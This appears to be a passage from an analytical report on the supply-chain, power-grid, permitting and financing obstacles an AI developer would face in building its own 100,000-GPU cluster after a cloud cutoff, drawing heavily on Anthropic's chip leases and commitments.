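Large customers protect themselves by committing years ahead. In August Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud business would deploy another 2 million GPUs over eight quarters, an average of 250,000 a quarter. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs are about five weeks of deliveries, and if Amazon needed a new cluster urgently, it could redirect chips already on the way. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments come to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems. Such commitments make it safer for Nvidia to order from TSMC and the memory makers, and in return the customer gets a claim on chips not yet made.

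Prepaying can help a buyer with no such record, because it shows the vendor that the order is serious. But it can't increase the supply of chips in the short run, and according to Huang it wouldn't move the buyer ahead of earlier orders. The best-placed customers don't have to prepay. Nvidia told investors that it had given some buyers with investment-grade credit longer to pay for large purchases. It also said that frontier developers generally can't yet borrow on such terms by themselves, so an independent developer would probably have to pay sooner than Amazon does.

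A few customers account for much of Nvidia's revenue. One direct customer provided 22% of it in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information*, and Hudson Labs lists three that provided 16%, 15% and 13% in the following six months. These figures don't show who ends up with the chips, because direct customers include distributors and server makers as well as cloud companies and AI developers. Nvidia's split between hyperscalers and everyone else is more useful. Hyperscalers bought 56% of its data center products by value in the quarter to October 2026, down from 69% a year earlier, going by the figures in Nvidia's *Revenue by Market Platform*.

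The shift suggests that Nvidia doesn't simply serve its biggest customers first. Many of the neoclouds that now buy from it are young, and xAI, with Tesla's help, got its first 100,000 GPUs when it was little more than a year old. A close relationship with Nvidia doesn't guarantee supply either. *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs* (Goldman, 2026) reported in April that the shortage had reached the company's researchers.

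No public figures compare how long new and established buyers wait for the same product. The best indirect evidence comes from the rental market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found in spring 2026 that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. An established buyer probably gets its chips sooner, but mainly because it committed earlier. A newcomer that planned a year ahead could do nearly as well. But a developer that loses its cloud access unexpectedly will have had no reason to order chips ahead of time, except as insurance.

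### Export licences

Nvidia needs a US export licence to ship advanced accelerators to China and certain other countries, or to companies with headquarters there. If the government refuses or delays the licence, the buyer must go without the chips or wait, even if it has the money and a good place in the queue. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia sold some H200s, an older product, to customers based in China under such licences, but these sales made up less than 1% of its data center revenue. It includes no Chinese data center sales in its forecasts.

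A US company that installs the chips in the United States needs no export licence. A developer that wants to build abroad, perhaps to get power sooner, has to consider that country's rules and the chance that they change before delivery. After the November 2026 rule, for example, Nvidia reportedly halted shipments to parts of Southeast Asia. It has since set up a permanent board committee to oversee national security and export compliance, according to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026). The committee may make Nvidia more cautious about buyers with complicated ownership, even when the sale is legal.

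### Accelerators from other companies

AMD is the simplest alternative because, like Nvidia, it sells its GPUs outright through server makers. A developer could order them without dealing with a cloud company. The developer would still have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and it wouldn't escape the shortage, since AMD also depends on TSMC and the same three memory makers. AMD has large customers to serve too, including OpenAI, which agreed in October 2025 to deploy up to 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs.

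Google long offered TPUs only for rent, but it now lets at least one outside developer buy them. Broadcom, Google's design partner, told investors in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of complete Ironwood TPU racks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a further deal with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of capacity. It isn't clear how much of this capacity Anthropic will own rather than rent. Nvidia's Jensen Huang claimed that same month that Anthropic accounted for all the growth in TPUs. He was talking down a competitor, but probably few others buy TPUs on this scale. A smaller developer couldn't count on the same terms, and one that Google had cut off from its cloud would have to ask Google to sell it the replacement chips.

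Customers mainly get Amazon's Trainium chips by renting them in Amazon's data centers. Amazon had deployed about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Epoch AI calculates that if these chips made up half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, Anthropic would have been using about 58% of them. If Amazon ended that access, Anthropic couldn't buy the same chips elsewhere and would have to move the work to a different kind of chip. It already runs its models on Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, so it could do this more easily than a developer that had only used Trainium.

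After a cutoff, a developer could buy Nvidia and AMD chips outright. Buying TPUs would require negotiating a large deal with Google, and Trainium would probably not be for sale.

### One order, two buyers

Buyers still have to wait after Nvidia delivers the chips. Epoch AI explains that Nvidia books a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a server maker that still has to build the racks and ship them. In its model of OpenAI's computing, Epoch AI assumes that a chip starts working between half a quarter and two quarters after the sale, with a median of about one quarter. The short end is realistic for experienced buyers. Nvidia says that hyperscalers brought their first Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

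Suppose that an established buyer and a new buyer each order 100,000 accelerators from Nvidia on 1 December 2026, and that both have a building with power by the time the chips arrive. The established buyer included the order in its forecast, so it waits 36 weeks, the shortest lead time in Hyperstack's range, and then needs half a quarter to get the chips working. The new buyer waits the full 52 weeks and then needs a whole quarter. The last column shows the case where Nvidia has already promised its 2027 production to others and the new buyer waits 18 months, which is how long Hyperstack says hyperscalers wait for Blackwell allocations.

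| | Established buyer | New buyer | New buyer, 2027 production already promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Nvidia's sale | Mid-August 2027 | End of November 2027 | Start of June 2028 |
| Chips working | Late September 2027 | End of February 2028 | Start of September 2028 |

The new buyer is five months behind in the first case and almost a year behind in the second. This assumes that the new buyer faces the longest lead time in the range, though Hyperstack doesn't say who waits longest. If Hyperstack's lead times already include server assembly, all the dates are several weeks too late. The last column is pessimistic but hard to rule out, because Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck at least until January 2028.

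A new buyer could get chips before any of these dates by taking over another customer's earlier order, as xAI did with Tesla's. It would need to find a customer willing to give up its place, and Nvidia would presumably have to agree.

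## Getting power and a building

The last example generously assumed that both buyers would have a building with power by the time their chips arrived. A facility for their 100,000 accelerators needs some 240 to 370 megawatts, including cooling, which is about as much as 200,000 to 300,000 American homes use on average. In the largest US data center markets, a developer that requests that much grid power today will probably wait longer for it than for chips.

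### How a large load connects to the grid

The developer first applies to the local utility, giving the site, the peak demand and a schedule for reaching that demand. Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid. They look for lines and transformers that would overload, including when a neighboring line fails, and check that the circuit breakers could interrupt a short circuit. They also test whether the grid would recover from a sudden disturbance, such as a data center switching to its batteries and removing hundreds of megawatts of demand within a second.

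If the studies find a problem, the utility must fix it before serving the full load. That may take one new transformer or many miles of new line. The developer signs a contract, posts a financial guarantee and pays for at least part of the work. The last step is energization, when the grid operator lets the site start drawing power.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of that state's grid, has switched to studying large loads in groups. Utilities used to study each load separately, but every new project could change the results for its neighbors. ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026) describes repeated restudies and a growing backlog. State regulators approved the switch in June 2026 for loads of 75 megawatts or more, starting with a group study called Batch Zero.

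Projects far enough along count as "base load", so ERCOT treats their demand as settled. To qualify, a project that wasn't yet running generally needed a customer and completed earlier studies. It also had to have ordered all equipment with a lead time of 18 months or more. Less advanced projects compete for the remaining capacity as "studied load". ERCOT tells each project how many megawatts it can have in each of the next six years, and the developer then has 30 days to sign a contract.

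To enter Batch Zero, most large loads had to post security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections*. That is $15 million for a 300-megawatt site, which is small for a developer buying $5.5 billion of chips. The deadline would be a bigger obstacle than the money for a developer that lost its cloud access now, because it has already passed.

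### How long the grid takes

ERCOT doesn't publish an average wait, but its schedule allows a rough estimate. A project outside Batch Zero has to join the next group. LLI Radar's *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*, an unofficial tracker, lists June 2027 as a possible start for modeling that group. ERCOT originally allowed about seven months between fixing the list for Batch Zero and reporting the results. At that pace, a developer that applied in December 2026 would learn its allocation in early 2028.

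The new applicant might then need new lines or a substation. Galaxy, which develops data centers in Texas, received ERCOT's approval for 830 megawatts in January 2026 and expects to energize the project in 2028. If the new applicant also needed about two years after approval, it would get power around 2030. A site near spare capacity could get some of its megawatts sooner. But ERCOT has said Batch Zero will finish late, so the next group may start late too.

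PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, has no comparable queue for large loads. Developers apply to their local utility, and any major upgrades go into PJM's regional plan. PJM (2025) told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) that it would set up a process for large loads if ordered to, but expected significant challenges.

The best official figure for the region comes from Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, the state with the most data centers. Its chief executive said a typical data center takes four to seven years to go from requesting power to being connected, according to Utility Dive. The wait used to be three or four years, Axios (2024) reported when Dominion first warned of seven.

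One Virginia substation for a data center has a need number from 2023 and a requested service date of July 2027. Under Dominion's plan, it would initially supply 26 megawatts in summer, rising to about 214 by 2029, so the customer would get its first power after about four years and most of it after about six. In one corridor where developers have asked for 13 new substations, Dominion is rebuilding most of the transmission line over three to four years.

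Some of the projects in the queues will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. Data centers have asked Dominion for about 70,000 megawatts, nearly three times its record peak, according to *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand* (JoJack, 2026). But PJM expects data center demand in its entire region to grow by no more than about 30,000 megawatts between 2025 and 2030. The queues should move faster once utilities remove the duplicate requests, which is one purpose of the deposits in Texas.

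Fewer duplicates won't help if there are too few power plants. According to pv magazine (2026), PJM has signed connection agreements for 103 gigawatts of generation and storage since 2020, but many of these projects aren't being built or face delays over state permits and equipment.

In June 2026 FERC ordered six regional grid operators to propose reforms for large loads, according to RMI, an energy research group. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) lists faster and more transparent studies among FERC's aims, along with rules for customers willing to reduce their demand when the grid is short. Those rules could help AI developers in particular, since training runs tolerate interruptions. But the operators still have to write the reforms, and they can't quickly build the missing lines.

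### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the Texas grid until they had audited the projects. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that he wanted to know each project's owners, finances, tax breaks, power and water use, and effects on its neighbors. Large customers had asked the grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the state's record demand, and about 90% of the requests came from data centers.

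ERCOT stopped work on Batch Zero the same day. It also stopped giving data centers of 75 megawatts or more permission to energize, which held up projects that were nearly finished. By late August, 17 large loads, mostly data centers, were waiting only for approval to energize, according to ERCOT officials in Utility Dive's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). Together they would eventually need 6.6 gigawatts. BloombergNEF, a research firm, warned that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of data center load and cost projects up to $15 billion, as Patel reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026).

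National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) noted that the order might not apply to sites that made all their own power, or to the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's area. On 21 September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. Because generators need air permits, this largely prevented developers from avoiding the order by making their own power.

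The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November, after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information on community impacts. One of the first went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center at its Starbase headquarters, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

The grid pause seems to have continued. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign as of 28 November that ERCOT had lifted it. ERCOT is due to report by 10 December on which projects remain eligible and how they affect communities, and regulators plan to discuss the findings a week later. It has provisionally classed 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts as base load and another 158 with 127.9 gigawatts as studied load. Together, the two groups amount to about twice the state's record demand, and ERCOT has excluded another 373 projects.

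Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised an immediate moratorium until the legislature passed "real protections" for Texans. She takes office on 19 January. Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026) explains that how long her freeze could last depends on the legislature and her legal powers. Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits* reports that she doesn't think she can stop projects that already have approval. The newsletter also describes a bill with majority support in the state senate that would take effect in September 2027. If she keeps approvals frozen until then, the pause will have lasted 13 months.

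A long freeze would matter nationally because Texas is due to host a quarter of the planned US AI buildout, according to a CNN figure that Bickerton cites in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). It would affect cloud companies as much as developers that want to own their clusters. But companies whose clusters are already running would gain an advantage, since the freeze applies only to new connections.

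### Electrical equipment and the building

A grid connection also needs equipment that has its own long waits. The following figures are approximate and mostly date from 2025, and strong demand since then may have lengthened the waits.

| Equipment | Purpose | Rough wait for a new order |
|---|---|---|
| Large power transformer | Lowers the voltage from the transmission line | 2 to 3 years |
| Switchgear and circuit breakers | Distribute power and isolate faults | 1 to 3 years, longest at high voltage |
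| Heavy-duty gas turbine | Generates 100 megawatts or more | 4 years or more |
| Smaller turbine or gas engine | Generates a few megawatts to about 50 | 1 to 3 years |
| Rented turbine on a trailer | Generates power until something permanent arrives | Weeks to months, if one is free |

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated the average wait for a large power transformer at about 128 weeks in mid-2025. A buyer can sometimes get one sooner by taking over a cancelled order or buying a refurbished unit, but a developer starting from nothing would be unwise to plan on it.

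The building takes much less time. SpaceX's projects show that a company in a hurry can convert a factory in about four months and put up a new data center in about five. Most current builds take 8 to 12 months. A conversion may therefore save several months, but an old building's main advantage is usually its electricity supply. A closed factory or bitcoin mine may still have a substation and the right to draw a large amount of power. Galaxy's main campus in Texas was a bitcoin mine, and ERCOT has provisionally accepted 800 megawatts there as base load, in addition to the 830 it approved in January. An existing site that adds less than 75 megawatts generally doesn't need ERCOT's large-load study.

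Older data centers were often designed for 5 to 10 kilowatts a rack, whereas a rack of 72 GB300s draws about 140 kilowatts and weighs nearly one and a half tonnes. A new owner may have to replace the cooling and much of the wiring and reinforce the floor. That work takes months, but it is still far quicker than waiting for a new grid connection.

### Making power on site

Many developers now plan to generate their own electricity, almost always from gas. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to US data centers. It estimates that on-site gas will provide 2.5 gigawatts, about a quarter of the power at the sites Anthropic has contracted for. Four-fifths of this will come from engines and simple-cycle turbines. These waste more fuel than a combined-cycle plant, which uses the turbine's exhaust heat to make more electricity,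 but they are quicker to install.

Anthropic has also bought commitments for 1.7 gigawatts of heavy-duty gas generators directly from manufacturers for $3.4 billion, or $2,000 per kilowatt. It rents nearly all of its computing, so its landlord or cloud provider would normally arrange the generators. If Anthropic later wanted its own site, it might already have a place in the queue for turbines.

On-site power usually costs more than grid power. At Anthropic's price, spread over 15 years at 10% interest, a turbine that ran nearly all the time would cost about $33 per megawatt-hour. Gas at $4 per million British thermal units would add about $40 in a simple-cycle turbine, bringing the total to $73. Maintenance, installation, a pipeline connection and spare turbines could easily push that above $100. US industrial customers paid an average of around $85 for grid power in 2025, including delivery.

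The extra cost of on-site power matters little to an AI developer. If on-site power cost $30 more per megawatt-hour, a 100-megawatt cluster would cost an extra $26 million a year to run. Its Nvidia systems would cost about $2.5 billion, or $500 million a year over a five-year life, so the developer would recover a year's extra power cost by starting less than three weeks earlier. This explains why companies accept inefficient turbines that no utility would choose for continuous use.

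On-site generation removes the power constraint for a company that already has turbines, but manufacturers can't supply everyone at once. The trailer-mounted turbines at Memphis show how much time this approach can save. GE Vernova, the largest maker of gas turbines, expected to finish 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations, and it produces roughly 20 gigawatts a year. The 177 gigawatts planned for data centers would take all of that output for almost nine years. Other manufacturers and smaller engines will supply part of it, but utilities are competing for the same machines to build some 200 gigawatts of new fossil-fuel plants for the grid.

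Air permits are the other obstacle. Under the Clean Air Act, a plant that could emit 250 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides generally needs a full review before construction starts. The threshold is 100 tons for some types of plant, and lower in places with very polluted air. The review includes an analysis of the best available pollution controls and a period for public comment, and often takes a year or more. Smaller sources can get a simpler state permit within months.

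The NAACP's first estimate for Southaven was 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year from 495 megawatts of turbines. At that rate, a plant would reach the 250-ton limit at about 73 megawatts, and a 300-megawatt plant would emit about 1,000 tons. Catalytic filters can remove around 90% of the nitrogen oxides, which could bring the larger plant below the limit, but the developer would have to buy the filters and wait for them too. If it ran the turbines without waiting for the filters, it would risk the kind of lawsuit that SpaceX now faces.

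A developer with turbines and permits may still want a grid connection as a backup, and must then rejoin the queue. The power company NRG plans a 1.2-gigawatt gas plant for a Texas data center, and ERCOT has provisionally put the project in Batch Zero as studied load, according to BIC Magazine's *NRG’s 1.2 GW Texas generation project advances through ERCOT’s batch zero process*. Building next to an existing power plant may not be quicker. Vistra (2026), which owns many power plants, warned regulators that under a draft of the new rules, approval to build next to one could take until well into the first half of 2028.

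### Local opposition

Residents can stop a project before it reaches any of these queues, because most new data centers need local zoning approval. They object to noise, water use, loss of land and the effect on electricity bills. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* reports that local opposition blocked 45 US projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter of 2026. An opinion article in Observer reports at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion for the first quarter, nearly as much as in all of 2025.

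The first-quarter count includes projects that were only delayed, while the second-quarter count covers those that opponents blocked, so the figures don't show that opposition weakened in the spring. Both counts are also second-hand, and the dollar values presumably come from developers' announcements, which tend to describe a campus at its full planned size. The number of active opposition groups is probably a better sign of the trend, and it rose from 396 to 833 during the first quarter, according to Observer. Hinojosa's victory suggests that the issue can now affect state elections as well as county zoning boards.

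A developer can save time by choosing a site that already has industrial zoning and a power supply. Neighbors may still object, but they have fewer formal opportunities to stop the project.

### The search for small sites

In September 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were exploring deals for existing facilities of about 20 to 30 megawatts, according to Tom's Hardware. CNBC cited people familiar with the talks. Anthropic had asked about sites in Britain and the Nordic countries, OpenAI had looked in the Nordics, and both had discussed similar sites in the United States. An OpenAI spokesperson said that different workloads need different infrastructure. Anthropic declined to comment.

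The sites are tiny compared with the companies' other plans. Anthropic has a deal worth about $45 billion with the neocloud Nscale for about 460 megawatts in West Virginia, and OpenAI has announced 8 gigawatts in Ohio alone. But those projects will take years, and both companies need more capacity now to serve their customers.

Small sites suit that work because a finished model can run on very few machines. One server with eight GPUs can run Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, though Meta needed more than 16,000 GPUs to train it, as Observer points out. Copies of a model can run in different cities without communicating with each other, but during training, slow links between sites would leave the accelerators waiting for each other.

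A 25-megawatt supply that also has to power cooling can support about 6,600 to 10,200 GB300s, equivalent to some 17,000 to 26,000 H100s. One small site could therefore handle a training run the size of Grok 2's, which was near the frontier two years ago, but the 100,000-chip cluster would need 10 to 15 such sites.

Researchers are trying to make training work across such distances. The Observer article, whose author works on the problem, cites a 2023 result in which Google DeepMind cut the communication between sites by a factor of about 500 without harming the model. In March 2026 a project called Templar trained a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections with more than 70 contributors. Its performance came close to that of Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. That is impressive for a model trained without a purpose-built cluster, but it puts distributed training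 nearly three years behind conventional training, and probably further, since Llama 2 wasn't the best model even in 2023. The largest companies do link big sites over private fiber, which is easier than coordinating a dozen small ones.

After a cloud cutoff, small sites could help a developer restore its service and revenue while it waited for a larger site where it could resume frontier training. The developer would be independent of the cloud provider only if it installed its own accelerators at these sites instead of renting the provider's. A landlord could still shut it out, but losing one 25-megawatt site would hurt much less than losing a single large one.

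Moving abroad doesn't necessarily avoid the grid problem. In Ireland, where data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, the grid operator effectively stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in early 2022. In December 2025 the energy regulator allowed new connections again, but required new data centers to provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand. Texas could end up with a similar requirement, since Abbott and Hinojosa have both called for data centers to pay for their own power infrastructure. A developer there would then need turbines or batteries even after reaching the front of ERCOT's queue.

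## Paying for an owned cluster

A cluster of 100,000 GB300s would cost about $8.4 billion, including the building and its power equipment. Anthropic, which rents nearly all of its computing, has enough cash to buy more than a dozen. A developer a tenth its size would have to spend almost two-thirds of its cash on one or borrow the money. Lenders and guarantors usually want rights over the cluster in return.

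### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Of this, $26 billion is for servers and networking, and $12 billion is for the land, building, cooling and electrical equipment. Epoch AI doesn't separate server costs from networking costs, so the split here relies on a rougher source, *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, an online compilation that draws on SemiAnalysis. It puts a rack of 72 GB200s at $3.1 million, or $3.9 million with networking and storage. At that ratio, servers would account for about four-fifths of the $26 billion.

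| | Per gigawatt of IT power | 100,000 GB300s (220 megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Servers with accelerators | $20.7 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Network and storage | $5.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Land, building, cooling and power equipment | $12 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Total | $38 billion | $8.4 billion |

Other estimates are similar. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the construction of a 400-megawatt US data center at about $4 billion, or $10 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a total of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Dividing by 1.14 to include the power used by other computing equipment gives $38.6 billion per gigawatt. Clusters of Nvidia's newer Rubin chips may cost about a quarter more for the same power, based on Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion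 Per Gigawatt*.

A developer that can't wait for a grid connection also has to buy generators. At the $2,000 per kilowatt that Anthropic agreed to pay, generators for this cluster would add $500 million to $750 million to its cost.

If the computing equipment lasts five years and the building 20, depreciation comes to about $1.3 billion a year. Running the cluster costs much less. Epoch AI assumes that a data center pays 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour and uses 71% of its capacity on average, which gives an electricity bill of about $130 million a year. In its model, maintenance, building staff, taxes and water add at most about $70 million more.

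In the same model, the full yearly cost, including a return on the money invested, is $8.5 million per megawatt, or $1.9 billion for this cluster. The chips' useful life affects this figure far more than the price of electricity does. The cluster would cost about $2.9 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted three years and $1.5 billion if it lasted seven, a difference of ten times the electricity bill. Lenders care about this too, because chips that lose their value quickly are poor security for a loan.

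### Cash and equity

A company that pays for its cluster out of advertising revenue, as Google and Meta largely do, gives nobody else a claim on its machines. But at its current scale, even Meta seeks outside financing. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* that Meta has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet.

A company without that kind of income can sell shares and never has to repay the money. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 raised $81.3 billion, and AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares privately, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Shareholders also can't seize the company's chips if it struggles. Anthropic's seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so the new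 shareholders have little formal say in how it uses its computing.

Suppliers can still attach conditions to their money. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune, reports that Google and AMD tie part of their funding to Anthropic's lease obligations or to putting their equipment into service.

### Loans secured on chips

A developer can get chips worth tens of billions of dollars without paying for them upfront if it agrees to rent them for several years. The deal usually runs through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company created to own and borrow against one project:

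1. The developer signs a long lease for chips that the vehicle doesn't yet have.
2. The vehicle borrows from banks, insurers and investment funds, which expect the lease payments to cover the debt.
3. The vehicle buys the chips and leases them to the developer.
4. The developer's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the lenders. If it stops paying, the lenders have a claim on the chips.

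Anthropic used this method in 2026 for more than a gigawatt of TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a vehicle called AI XPV Platform, which leases the chips to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from sales of the chips, guarantees $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can either take over the lease or have the racks sold, and it must then cover most of those lenders' losses. Dina, relaying Bloomberg, names Google as the guarantor instead. Broadcom is more likely, because Epoch AI describes Broadcom's obligations in detail and capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, also finds that Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of the debt.

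The guarantee makes borrowing cheaper. The largest part of the debt, $24 billion, has Broadcom's support and pays 5.75% interest, while the $4.5 billion without support pays 8.5%. The lower rate saves $660 million a year. Broadcom's support accounts for only part of that saving, since the lenders of the $24 billion also get their money back first.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced a second vehicle worth $63 billion. Broadcom's guarantee for this vehicle covers less of the lenders' risk. If Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding debt, Broadcom pays the difference. For example, if the lenders were still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay $9 billion to bring the total to $29 billion, and the lenders would lose $11 billion.

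Anthropic can also borrow from Broadcom to make its lease payments. Under a March 2026 deal, it may issue Broadcom up to $42 billion of notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 15% below the market price. This credit would help Anthropic keep its leased chips for a while after a cloud cutoff, but the lost revenue could trigger the higher rate and the conversion right while Anthropic still needed the money.

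Nvidia supports some of its large customers in similar ways. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that Nvidia would invest up to $2 billion in a vehicle that would buy Nvidia GPUs and rent them to xAI. If the deal went ahead as described, even xAI doesn't directly own every chip in its clusters.

### Buildings that other companies own

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how a financing vehicle can pay for a building. Meta said in October 2025 that funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl would own 80% of the project and Meta 20%. The development budget of about $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips. Meta leases the campus for an initial four years and can extend the lease. If Meta leaves within the first 16 years and the campus has lost value, it may owe the investors a capped payment. The lenders therefore rely largely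 on Meta's credit, while Meta keeps control of the computers.

Anthropic, which has a much shorter financial record, has needed stronger companies to support its landlords' borrowing. Epoch AI describes five sites with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power, where developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centers. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent the buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic. The debt is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, or nearly nine-tenths of Epoch AI's general estimate of construction costs, so lenders are probably paying for most of the work. They are willing to lend partly because Google has promised to cover some of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. Google benefits because the buildings will hold its TPUs.

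By June 2026 Anthropic wanted to lease and manage data centers itself. It had signed more than a dozen preliminary agreements for US sites totaling more than a gigawatt and was discussing a Google guarantee for its rent, according to Reuters' *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google*, which relays The Information. Anthropic then signed at least one large lease. Capefearadvisors found it in a July filing by the developer TeraWulf, which will deliver about 401 megawatts in Kentucky in 2027 and 2028 under the 20-year lease.

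In August Anthropic announced a partnership with the asset manager Macquarie and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund. Their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. Macquarie (2026) says that its funds and GIC will own Theseus and provide most of the equity for each project. The partners gave no budget, sites or schedule, as Dina points out, so it isn't clear how soon Anthropic will get any capacity from Theseus.

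Under a strategy Anthropic calls "Anthropic Direct", partners provide the land, power and operations, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*. Anthropic aims to depend less on suppliers that also compete with it. It would still depend on landlords and lenders, but they have less reason than a competing AI developer to want it to fail.

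### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments on 30 June 2026, according to the October prospectus, which thezvi quotes. The total was almost the same at the end of September, when unused bank credit brought the money available to $146.6 billion. The November share sales then raised another $107.3 billion, most of which went to Anthropic and the rest to fees and existing investors who sold shares.

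Reported totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to $901 billion, largely because journalists used different drafts of the prospectus and counted different contracts. The lowest figure covers agreements with computing providers and apparently leaves out the chip leases.

The $518 billion in Reuters' September article *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* covers six partners: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom, AMD and xAI. Adding $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda gives roughly the "over $600 billion" in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*, MarketWatch reached $807 billion in October by including potential spending as well as firm contracts. Larger SpaceX contracts and up to $150 billion of Google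 chips reserved for later years would account for most of the increase.

Anthropic published its own total of $895.4 billion in November, which rose to $900.9 billion eight days later. The total includes leases that run until 2045. Of the first figure, $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as permits and financing, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos*. That leaves about $680 billion in firm commitments. The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of arrangements without a fixed price, which Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* lists separately.

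The payments due soon matter more than any of these totals for judging whether Anthropic could afford its own cluster. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). At its third-quarter pace of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, Anthropic's revenue would nearly cover the first year's payments, but not its other expenses.

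### Money or time

Anthropic is currently limited more by time than by money. The $8.4 billion cluster would use about 6% of the cash and investments it held in September, and its yearly cost would equal ten days of revenue.

Anthropic also ran short of computing while it had more than $130 billion available. When demand exceeded its contracted capacity in the third quarter, it bought $5 billion of short-term computing, which Infobae reports costs much more than long contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this spending helped turn an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic attributes its better revenue per dollar of computing to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months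 ahead. A company can buy some capacity at short notice for a high price, but that can't make up for a year in which nobody ordered chips.

Money could later become the tighter limit. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver the capacity, which is about one and a half times Anthropic's current revenue. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether it uses it or not, while many of its customers can cut their spending with little notice.

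A cloud cutoff would make this mismatch much worse, since revenue would fall at once. Anthropic might still owe money to the provider that cut it off. It can cancel its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft only after a serious breach by the provider, according to Infobae. An unjustified cutoff would probably count as one, but a provider that acted on a government order would have a good argument that it had not breached the contract.

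A developer a tenth of Anthropic's size would have about $13 billion in cash and $6.8 billion in yearly revenue. The same cluster would take 64% of that cash, and the cluster's yearly cost would take more than a quarter of the revenue. The developer could build a smaller cluster, but a frontier training run is no cheaper for a small company. Few developers of that size have raised so much cash, so the comparison understates the burden for most of them.

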